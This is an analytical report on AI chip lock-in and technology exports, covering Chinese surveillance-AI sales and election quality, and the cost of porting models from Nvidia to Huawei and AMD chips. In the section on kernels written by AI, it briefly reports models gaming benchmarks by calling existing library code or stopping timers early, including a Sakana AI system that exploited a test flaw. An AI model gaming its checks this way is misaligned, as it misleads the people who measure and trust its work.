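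China sells many things to many countries, so the researchers compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods. Relative to those goods, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The researchers found no such difference for American surveillance AI. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy.

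The timing of the purchases suggests that governments wanted the technology in response to unrest. In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal was 7 to 10 percentage points higher in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. These estimates are imprecise, but the researchers found no similar rise in the years just before or after, in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

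Beraja and colleagues then looked at elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Election quality, as measured by factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias, fell more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. The researchers suggest that a government's decision to tighten its control may have led to both the imports and the decline, and they do not claim that one caused the other.

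Two comparisons support this reading. Imports of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline of about the same size, though the estimate was less precise. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no consistent decline. If the equipment itself spread Chinese rules, we would expect a clearer difference between the two suppliers and some effect in democracies. Surveillance equipment from any country may still help governments that already want to repress people.

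The researchers also report that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. With so few countries, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, found that Huawei projects led to more digital repression in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies. Effects like this are hard to establish because governments choose their suppliers. A government that plans to arrest its online critics has a reason to buy a monitoring system first, so repression may rise after the purchase even if the system makes little difference. A more convincing test would use an event that changed which countries received the equipment but was unrelated to their governments' intentions, such as a sudden cut in Chinese lending.

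Suppliers' employees may matter more than the equipment they sell. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this. If the report is right, the buyers received help with repression that was not part of any technical standard.

### Can AI chips carry rules in the same way?

AI Frontiers rejects Kratsios's comparison with 5G because 5G equipment ties buyers to its maker's software, but AI chips do not. Dean Ball, the main author of the White House order on AI exports, accepts part of the objection. He has written that the United States could end up subsidising foreign data centres that run Chinese models.

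Ball proposes that American model developers work with chip suppliers and data-centre operators to build and run AI services abroad. One such programme, OpenAI for Countries, offers local versions of ChatGPT. The chips could still run any model, but the operator would decide which. However, most of the deals announced by late 2025 were ordinary hardware sales, often without public conditions on which models the chips would run.

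In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) suggest another way hardware and software could become tied together. They include wireless networks and connected devices in the AI stack, and they expect China to be a strong supplier of AI for factories and robots. A factory that buys robots, network equipment and models as one system may be unable to replace just the model. But Goujon and colleagues warn against assuming that governments will readily give up sovereignty for technology, and they think China's strategy would suffer if rich countries closed their markets to its connected devices.

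In the historical cases, a rule spread when someone had written it into the specification or the licence and could enforce it on people who wanted the product. DVD manufacturers needed the keys, and users of export GSM networks could not choose a stronger cipher. Nobody wrote a rule of conduct into VHS, and the IETF refused to write one into the internet's protocols. WAPI and the Clipper chip contained rules, but too few people outside their governments' reach wanted either technology. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so we can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed.

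The rules that spread were also narrow enough for a machine to follow. A DVD player can check a region code, and a phone can use whichever cipher the network selects. Many AI safety practices, such as delaying a release, require human judgement. A downloaded model can refuse requests without it, but users can remove the refusals, much as DVD owners could bypass the encryption with DeCSS.

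## Engineering tests of moving AI software off Nvidia chips

Nvidia's hold on open-weight models comes from the software between the weights and the chip. Any accelerator with enough memory can do a model's arithmetic, so Nvidia lacks the kind of hold that let film studios make rules for DVD players, which were useless without the right key. Moving a model to another chip means replacing that software, checking that the model's answers are still right, and keeping the new software up to date. Estimates of the work range from a few extra weeks for a few developers to more than half a year for a team of ten.

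### One multiplication on two chips

In PyTorch, a programmer multiplies two tables of numbers with one line, `y = x @ w`. If both tables are in an Nvidia chip's memory, PyTorch passes the job to its CUDA code, which calls Nvidia's cuBLAS library. cuBLAS contains many multiplication kernels and selects one that suits the tables' size and number format. The CUDA runtime then starts that kernel on the chip.

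The arithmetic is easier than getting the numbers to the processor. Suppose each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and each number in the tables is used in 4,096 of them. Fetching a number from memory outside the processor is slow. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that it also takes hundreds of times as much energy as a calculation. A good kernel therefore copies a block of each table into small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and reuses it. With blocks of 128 by 128, it fetches each number only 32 times. It also loads the next block while it multiplies the current one.

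Abraham and Okoli measured how much these refinements matter. On an Nvidia T4, they multiplied tables of this size with a simple kernel that used blocks of 32 by 32 and left out most of the other tricks. It ran at 0.72 trillion operations a second, about 9 percent of cuBLAS's speed. If a company ported its software with kernels like that, its service would work but would need about eleven times as many chips.

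The same line of Python runs on an Ascend once the programmer has put the tables in that chip's memory. An add-on called torch_npu sends the multiplication to a kernel in CANN's library instead of cuBLAS, as Yu (2026) explains in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. The chip's layout differs from Nvidia's. A "cube" unit multiplies blocks of numbers, a vector unit does simpler work such as adding two lists, and a third unit moves data between memories, so the best block size and the best time to fetch each block also differ.

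The best way to divide a kernel's work can differ even within one family of chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed memory reads on an Ascend 950PR, one of Huawei's newest chips. With 56 pieces of work running at once, a read took 182 nanoseconds, but with 64 pieces it took 391. The chip has 56 vector cores, so the last eight pieces probably had to wait for a second round. Huawei also sells versions of the 950 with other numbers of cores, and a kernel that divides its work well for one version may divide it badly for another.

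If CANN's library already has a fast kernel for an operation, the user may notice no difference. Problems are more likely when a model developer invents a new kind of attention, because the chipmaker then has to add support for it. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch's compiler can often generate a kernel for an unfamiliar combination of operations. Yu found that this compiler did not work with the software for serving models on Ascend, so that software ran such operations one at a time.

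### The rest of what CUDA supplies

HCCL is Huawei's counterpart to NCCL, the library that moves data between Nvidia's chips. The two differ in their commands, speeds and handling of failures, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article from the Chinese technology publication Leiphone (雷峰网). The article warns that one mistake in adapting them can ruin an entire training run without producing an error message.

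Number formats cause problems that are harder to notice. To save memory, developers often store weights in 8 bits instead of 16, using formats such as INT8, which spaces its values evenly, or FP8, which packs them more closely near zero. The difference matters because, as Patel and Singh note, a few of the values inside a large model are often around 100 times as big as the rest. If an INT8 scale runs from −100 to 100, its steps are about 0.79 apart, so a value of 1 becomes 0.79 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. Engineers can avoid these errors by rescaling the numbers or handling the big ones separately. But if a new chip doesn't support the format in which the developer published the model, someone has to convert the model and test it again.

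CUDA also comes with profilers that show which kernels are slow, and checkers that can point to the line of code that read the wrong part of memory. Engineers have used these tools for years, and when they get stuck, someone has usually asked the same question online. This experience may be the hardest part of CUDA to copy, since a rival can write a profiler fairly quickly but can't give its users ten years of practice with it.

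### Two jobs on sixteen Ascend chips

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, reported in July 2026 what happened when he moved two demanding jobs to Huawei's hardware. He used one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips and vLLM-Ascend, a version of vLLM that Huawei's side maintains. In the first job, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers of 20 other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to tens of thousands of questions per model about safety and values. In the second, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an added image reader answered exam questions that combine text and pictures.

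Neither job ran on the software as supplied, and Yu had to write twelve patches for vLLM-Ascend. Some faults stopped the program from starting. Others appeared only with the first real request, because the start-up check used a different part of the code. The worst kind gave no warning. When Yu split the model between two groups of chips, the software merged several streams of numbers at the boundary, and the model kept running on corrupted data.

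Most of the faults came from unusual combinations. The software's developers had tested it with text models that were not split in this way but had apparently never tried a split model that also read images. To get correct and stable results, Yu turned off several features that would have made the service faster.

Even after the patches, the chips sometimes failed under sustained load and crashed the program. The error messages contained little more than a numerical code and a list of memory addresses, so Yu could rarely find the cause. Instead, he ran a second program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. Each restart took several minutes.

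The marking job ran best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests waited in the queue, each stream slowed about fivefold, and the server completed less work overall than with four.

Both jobs eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 percent on one exam and 48.0 percent on a harder version. These scores equalled or beat the ones Yu got running the model in its original software. Yu describes the hardware as capable and blames the software for most of the trouble.

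This evidence is useful because Yu had no chips to sell and listed each fault. But he did not run the same jobs on Nvidia's chips, so his figures don't show how much speed a user loses by moving. He also chose hard cases. He had made the image model by joining two existing models, so nobody else could have tested it, and a hospital running an ordinary text model would probably have run into fewer faults.

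Yu's most important finding for lock-in is that patching, tuning and testing must be repeated with every upgrade, which he calls a recurring "tax". vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of vLLM and lags behind it, so a new version of either can undo a patch or change the model's answers without warning. Yu concludes that engineering makes up most of the total cost of using such chips. That may be true, but he counted patches rather than hours or dollars, so a buyer can't work out from the study how much to budget.

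### Where the 50 percent figure comes from

The best-known estimate is that moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense. It comes from Chang's article in the South China Morning Post on 10 August 2026 about why Chinese laboratories still train their best models on Nvidia's chips. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, a summary from a Mexican university, repeats the figure without attributing it to anyone. Another summary, *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), attributes it to a single researcher. The figure is one person's estimate for moving an established operation, not a measured average.

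The same article estimated that a few developers might need several extra weeks to move a popular open model such as DeepSeek's, because they can change the code and build on other people's work. It estimated that a difficult move could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year. Observatorio Global UDLAP gives Kimi K3 as an example of a difficult move and calls it closed-source, but Moonshot has published K3's weights. Weights alone don't help much with training, however. Engineers also need the training code, and they may have to rebuild parts of it if the developer has kept it private.

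Ten engineers working for half a year do five engineer-years of work, which would cost $1 million at an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. If such a move really does raise a large project's cost by half, most of the increase must come from delay and computing time rather than salaries. An executive at a Chinese technology company made a similar point in *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, a 2025 press article, estimating that the move would disrupt AI development for about three months. The article also reported that most companies planned to keep training on the Nvidia chips they had and to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model).

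Inference is easier to move than training because failures are less disruptive. Yu could restart his server and lose a few minutes, whereas a training run may need thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend 910 chips at the authorities' urging and ran into unstable performance and slow connections between chips. Most public tests, including Yu's, cover only inference, so they probably understate how hard it would be for a laboratory to move everything.

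Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it developed its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 of them, and *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models that developers had trained on local chips by June. These examples are limited evidence about switching costs, because a team that designs a new model for a new cluster doesn't have to convert its old training code first.

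### Translating CUDA or writing in another language

AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in GPUs, tries to make conversion nearly automatic. Its counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, includes HIP, a programming interface that deliberately resembles CUDA's. A tool called HIPIFY renames the commands in a CUDA program, so that `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. The programmer then compiles the result for AMD's chips. Many AI developers can skip these steps because the AMD version of PyTorch accepts commands that contain the word "cuda" and runs them on AMD's hardware.

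Renaming commands doesn't help where a program depends on how the chip works. Nvidia's chips run the parallel strands of a kernel, called threads, in groups of 32, while some of AMD's use groups of 64. A kernel that adds up one number from each thread in a group, and is written for groups of 32, may leave out half the numbers on such an AMD chip. The program still compiles and runs, but the total is wrong. Programmers usually have to rewrite kernels that use Nvidia's special matrix instructions, because AMD's matrix instructions take blocks of different shapes.

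A translator that worked on compiled programs would help users who don't have the source code. One such project, ZLUDA, was still a prototype when Atif, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) surveyed the options in *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection*. Nvidia's CUDA licence also forbids customers from decompiling the output of its tools to run it on another company's chips.

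Atif and colleagues, physicists and engineers mostly at American national laboratories, spent several years converting particle-detector software to run on different companies' GPUs. They tried HIP and several portability layers, which let programmers write code once and compile it for each chip. None was best for every program. One layer, Kokkos, added tens of microseconds to the start of each kernel, which hardly matters for a long calculation but can greatly slow a program made of very short kernels. With one compiler, a simple operation for updating a shared counter ran 35 times slower than in CUDA, although later versions closed most of the gap. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all supply fast libraries for generating random numbers, but each library has its own commands, so programmers have to change their code to switch between them.

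AI software should be easier to move than particle physics software. Most of a language model's computing time goes to a handful of operations, so it is practical for engineers to tune each one for each chip. But tuning is slow. Leiphone reports that experienced engineers often spend weeks on a single multiplication kernel, and that a poor kernel may reach only 20 percent of a chip's potential performance.

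Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, makes this work much faster. The programmer describes in Python what should happen to each block of data, and a compiler decides how to divide the computation among threads. The programmer gives up some control, and the compiler limits how fast the kernel can run. AMD maintains a version for its own chips, but Leiphone considers Triton's support for non-Nvidia chips weak.

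TileLang, which began at Peking University, also works in blocks and handles much of the detail automatically, but it lets the programmer decide which memory holds each block and how far ahead to fetch the next one. According to Leiphone, a multiplication kernel that takes more than 500 lines in CUDA takes about 30 in TileLang. To support a new chip, engineers add a module that translates the general instructions into that chip's own, without changing the rest of the system. TileLang officially supports chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Huawei, and its features are most complete on Nvidia's.

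In benchmarks by TileLang's developers on Nvidia chips, a TileLang kernel that picks out the most relevant pieces of text was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. For matrix multiplication, TileLang only matched Nvidia's cuBLAS library. The second result is more impressive because Nvidia's experts have spent years on cuBLAS, whereas ordinary PyTorch may have had no specially tuned kernel for the first task.

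### What DeepSeek released for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a version of TileLang for Huawei's Ascend 950, along with five libraries for multiplication, communication between chips, attention and other common operations. *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's announcement, which called TileLang "a simpler programming model" than CUDA. According to 龙玥's article on a Chinese business news site, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek also said that every library matched one it had already published for Nvidia's chips, and that every TileLang kernel it used in training had a fast version for Ascend.

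DeepSeek added that the libraries came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests, which it chose itself. A kernel that comes close to an Ascend chip's limit can still be slower than the same kernel on a more powerful Nvidia chip.

Shan and Patel, who analyse the chip industry for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, looked at the release in October and judged Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Three months earlier, Yu had called much of the same ecosystem immature. Yu used an older chip and older software, which explains part of the difference. But the two accounts also describe different users. DeepSeek designed the model, employs some of the best kernel engineers in the world and had help from Huawei's team, while Yu used the public version of vLLM-Ascend. Both accounts can be accurate, and a hospital's experience would be closer to Yu's.

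DeepSeek then began to publish the software that users like Yu lack. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the software that serves its own products, for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code that runs its public DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash service on Ascend. According to DeepSeek's figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), half of all requests on those machines began receiving an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

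That is good service, but the system probably didn't read each request in full in 277 milliseconds. The average request contained 98,440 tokens, so this would have meant processing about 355,000 tokens a second for a single user. More probably, the system had stored its work on earlier parts of each conversation and read only what was new. A customer whose requests are all different would probably wait longer. DeepSeek also reported that each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices, but this revenue figure doesn't show whether an Ascend produces an answer more cheaply than an Nvidia chip does.

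*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that small teams no longer need to start from scratch. This is true for some teams. As Chu describes it, the published version supports one model and runs on one recent generation of chips from each company. It also does only offline inference, which means processing requests in batches rather than answering users live. Yu's marking job was offline, but the code would not have helped him because he had the wrong generation of Ascend chips.

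The release is evidence both for and against the claim that open models tie their users to particular chips. DeepSeek's model now runs well on Huawei's newest chips, which makes those chips easier to sell. But the same tools work on Nvidia's chips, so a customer who adopts them can move back almost as easily. DeepSeek published matching libraries for both, which it would not have done if it wanted to tie its model to one company's chips.

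### Kernels written by AI

KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual test of how well AI systems write kernels. For each of 250 pieces of PyTorch code, a model must write kernels that do the same job. The benchmark measures how many kernels are correct and how many are both correct and faster than PyTorch. When it came out, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks.

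Later in 2025, Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin on this kind of problem by letting it run its kernels, see the errors and try again. The share of correct kernels rose from 56 to 82 percent, and their average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. So before the training, most of the kernels worked, but the average one would have made the program slower.

In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied similar training to two kinds of hardware. They work for Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker whose counterpart to CUDA is called MUSA. They used the company's own chips to train two models that write kernels for both CUDA and MUSA. On KernelBench and a version adapted for MUSA, the larger model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both correctness and speed. The smaller one, with 9 billion parameters, matched or beat the leading closed models. A small company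 could afford to run a model of that size on a single chip.

Reaching this result took a lot of training data that didn't already exist. Programmers have published many examples of CUDA code for a model to learn from, but few for newer chips. Early in the project, the model got almost nothing right on some basic operations, including several kinds of convolution, which is common in image processing. Cheng and colleagues generated many extra examples and kept the ones that compiled and gave correct answers.

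Cheng and colleagues' checking software also looks for cheating and penalises it. A model rewarded for fast kernels may call PyTorch's existing multiplication command instead of writing a kernel, or start the work so that the timer stops before the work is finished. Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory, announced in 2025 that its system had sped up kernels by 10 to 100 times, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test.

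These results show that AI can now do much of the routine work of moving a model, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace experts. Moore Threads has a commercial interest in the results because it sells one of the two kinds of chip tested, and KernelBench compares kernels with PyTorch rather than with the best code a specialist could write. For a plain matrix multiplication on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch is nearly as fast as the best specialist code because it calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's optimized library. For an unusual combination of operations, PyTorch may be easy to beat. Still, models have been improving so quickly that any 2025 estimate of porting costs is probably too high.

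### A large buyer and a small one

The earlier comparison of a large laboratory with a start-up left out the cost of maintaining the adapted software. This version, also with invented numbers, includes it. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on computing and could save 25 percent by moving to another company's chips. Adapting its software would cost $60 million once, and maintaining it would cost $20 million a year afterwards. A start-up that spends $2 million a year on computing could also save 25 percent, but it would face the same costs as the laboratory if it did all the work itself.

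| | Laboratory | Start-up doing its own port | Start-up using a shared port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | $250 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Upkeep per year | $20 million | $20 million | $100,000 |
| One-off cost | $60 million | $60 million | $300,000 |
| Time to recover the one-off cost | About 3 months | Never | 9 months |

Moving off Nvidia chips makes financial sense for the laboratory but not for the start-up. Even if someone else paid the $60 million, upkeep alone would cost the start-up 40 times what it saved. Under the assumptions used earlier for the hospital (a four-year horizon and a 10 percent discount rate), a buyer would need to spend about $156 million a year on computing before moving alone was worthwhile.

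The last column shows the case where the laboratory or the chipmaker publishes its adapted software, as DeepSeek has. The start-up then pays only to install it, test it and keep up with new versions, so it should leave Nvidia too. Chipmakers have good reason to provide such software. Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, as a Huawei engineer explained in Chi and Xu (2026), *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. All vLLM users can therefore share one connection to Ascend, which Huawei's engineers help to maintain.

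But the shared software has to be fast as well as correct. If it runs at 80 percent of the speed the buyers expected, they need a quarter more chips, and the saving shrinks from 25 percent to about 6 percent. The laboratory would still recover its money in about 17 months. The start-up would save $125,000 a year but spend $100,000 of it on upkeep, so it would need 12 years to recover its $300,000. At 75 percent of the expected speed, neither would save anything. Portable programming tools are often slow enough for this to matter. Abraham and Okoli put them at 50 to 80 percent of native speed.

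The upkeep figure is just as important, and Yu's experience suggests that $100,000 may be too low. He used a shared port, and it still needed twelve patches. If the start-up needed three engineers at $200,000 each to maintain its Ascend chips, they would cost more than the whole saving. The start-up might do better to rent the model from a company that has already paid for the move.

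## Which chips laboratories and users of open-weight models run on

Some of the largest AI laboratories have already moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips. According to Just Security's 2025 article *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia's chips for its early breakthroughs but now trains its Gemini models on Google's TPUs. Anthropic also started on Nvidia's chips. According to the article, it had shifted most of its computing elsewhere by 2025, tuning its training for Amazon's Trainium while also using TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

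Outsiders can't check the word "most" because Anthropic doesn't disclose which chips trained which model or how it divides its work among its chips (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*).

Public sources collected by Ríos and colleagues link OpenAI to the same three kinds of chip as Anthropic, and Meta to chips from Google and AMD. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia chips. These cases count against Huang's claim to Patel that Anthropic was a unique instance. A better objection would have been that Google and Amazon design their own chips and have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so none of the three chose a supplier the way an ordinary customer would. They also spend enough on computing to recover the cost of a move quickly. CUDA evidently doesn't lock in the biggest buyers,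 but it may still lock in smaller ones, such as hospitals.

Nvidia has kept its market share despite these departures. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, estimates that share from how much chip packaging each company uses. Nearly all American AI chips need a type of packaging that joins the processor to its memory, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does. Nvidia used about 60 percent of TSMC's capacity for this packaging in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. If each company gets about the same computing power from a given amount of packaging capacity, Nvidia's American rivals supplied more than a third of the total in 2025.

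Customers have less choice than these percentages suggest, because Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips rather than sell them. A company that wanted to own its machines therefore had few alternatives to Nvidia apart from AMD, whose share was small. The percentages also depend on which companies had reserved factory space, so they are a poor guide to what customers would have bought if every chip had been plentiful.

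### Chinese laboratories kept training on Nvidia

Most Chinese laboratories stayed with Nvidia, even though they had political reasons to leave that American ones didn't have. AI Frontiers' count of 100 out of 103 Chinese models trained on American hardware in 2024 has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out only in January 2024.

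Both counts stop before the Chinese government's later efforts to move laboratories onto domestic chips, and they give a small experimental model the same weight as a leading one. More recently, Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of May 2026. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of the 3,876 models they could analyse, or 41 percent. For at least 40 percent, they found no sign of any chip. Among well-known laboratories, only Zhipu had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

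This method probably overstates Nvidia's share of the models for which there is some indication of the hardware used. It counts the word "CUDA" as strong evidence, but a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. The lack of information about the other models is even harder to interpret. A Chinese laboratory that trained on Nvidia chips it wasn't supposed to have would have good reason not to mention them.

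Laboratories' chip purchases are also ambiguous evidence of loyalty to CUDA. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Nvidia made about a million H20s, a chip weakened to satisfy American export rules, in 2024 and that Chinese customers bought almost all of them. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, so most of the H20's buyers could not have bought an Ascend instead.

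Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen below 60 percent, and Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. This isn't good evidence of a change in preferences either, because Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip in 2025. When Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, Chinese companies couldn't order it for several months, and then only for certain institutions and uses.

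The clearest evidence of which chips laboratories prefer comes from those that have used both Nvidia's and Huawei's. Liu and Osawa report in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* that, after government pressure, DeepSeek decided to train some of its models on Huawei's Ascend chips but kept using Nvidia's for its largest.

Cunningham (2026) offers a technical reason in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimating that one Nvidia GB300 can replace about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs for answering users' queries, but eight to ten for training a leading model. Answering queries depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the GB300 is only about twice as fast at this. Training depends more on arithmetic speed and on thousands of chips constantly exchanging results. These figures come from a model of the hardware, since nobody has published a direct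 comparison of the two chips on a large training run. Still, they fit the observed pattern and suggest that better software alone wouldn't bring all of this work to Huawei.

Cunningham also checked Meituan's statement that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of text:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

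LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rules out Huawei's newer models and points to the 910B or something similar. At plausible speeds, 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days to train it.

Cunningham therefore found the claim believable, although Meituan didn't reveal how long the training took or how much of the chips' power it used. LongCat scores close to Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks, well behind the leading models. In his view, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

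### What happened when DeepSeek released V4

DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview on 24 April 2026, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether open-weight models tie their users to particular chips. DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers several weeks with the model before the release to tune their software. Reuters reported that American chipmakers got no early access. If early tuning ties users to a chip, V4 should have run badly on Nvidia's chips, at least at first.

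DeepSeek V4 ran well on American chips from the first day. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici, Chen and four colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) tested the larger version, V4-Pro, on those chips and tracked its speed for six weeks. They also examined how Huawei's software ran the smaller version, V4-Flash.

| Chip and serving software | On release day | Afterwards |
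|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with vLLM or SGLang | Worked without major problems | On the B200 with vLLM, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold by 5 June |
| Nvidia, with its own TensorRT-LLM | Did not work | Produced corrupted text for over a week until outsiders repaired it |
| AMD MI355X, with SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens a second for each user | More than 100 times the throughput within 26 days |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, with CANN | Worked, and served part of DeepSeek's own traffic | No comparable series of measurements |

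Nvidia's own program failed because part of it could handle numbers only in rows of 4,096, the size that V4-Flash uses, while V4-Pro uses rows of 7,168. A check in the program caught the mismatch and stopped it. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and the program then ran but produced nonsense. SemiAnalysis eventually wrote the fix. Meanwhile, Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang, open projects with contributors from many companies. So on release day Nvidia benefited from other people's work on software for its chips, which is the network effect that Huang described.

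AMD's customers waited about a month for good performance. The model ran on AMD's chips on the first day, but much more slowly than people read, because the software kept falling back on general-purpose code. AMD's engineers then replaced that code with optimized kernels. A month's delay would matter to a company that sells access to the newest models, but probably not to a hospital.

AMD's first day is also a reason to be cautious about other chipmakers' announcements. TrendForce reported that V4's launch was the first time Chinese chips had collectively been ready for a new model on release day, and that the chipmaker Cambricon had published its adapted code. Shan and colleagues counted only Nvidia's and Huawei's software as ready. The two accounts may differ because "ready" can mean anything from generating one token a second to running a full commercial service.

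Huawei's readiness was a real advance, because only Nvidia's software had worked on the first day when DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models more than a year earlier. But we can't say how far Huawei started behind Nvidia or whether it caught up over the following weeks. Shan and colleagues had measured V4's speed on Huawei's chips but kept the direct comparison for a later article, and the first-day benchmark figures came from Huawei itself. The best substitute is Cunningham's estimate that about three Ascend 950DTs match one GB300. He also calculates that the two use roughly the same energy per token, so Huawei's main disadvantage in answering users would be needing more chips, more cables between them and more space.

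### What DeepSeek built for each chip

The model's technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), helps explain why V4 suited both companies' hardware. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. The experts are spread over many chips, so for each token the system must send a list of numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts, do the calculations there and send the results back. If the chips do these steps one after another, they spend much of their time waiting.

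DeepSeek solved this by dividing the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips calculate with one wave, they receive the numbers for the next and send back the results of the previous one. Communication adds no delay if the calculation takes at least as long. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert takes 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of communication, where *h* is the length of the list sent and *d* is the expert's internal width. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and a faster one brings little benefit.

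That helps any company whose chips have slow connections, whether or not they come from Huawei. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and found that typical workloads ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good conventional software. This compares each chip with itself, so it doesn't show which company's chip was faster. V4 also needs much less memory for long texts, which is useful on any chip. After processing a million tokens, V4-Pro stores a tenth as much information about them as DeepSeek's previous model did.

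At first DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of this code, called MegaMoE. V4's speed on Nvidia's B300 with SGLang tripled in less than a week, mainly because of MegaMoE and a better division of the experts among chips. In the spring, then, DeepSeek was giving the public better-tuned code for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, although it supposedly favoured Huawei. It released its libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips in September.

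V4 is therefore evidence against a strong tie. Early access probably helped Huawei, which was ready on the first day, but it didn't stop Nvidia's customers from using the model. A harder test would be a popular model whose developer refused to write any CUDA code. Outsiders would then have to write it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said DeepSeek had trained V4-Flash partly on Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls.

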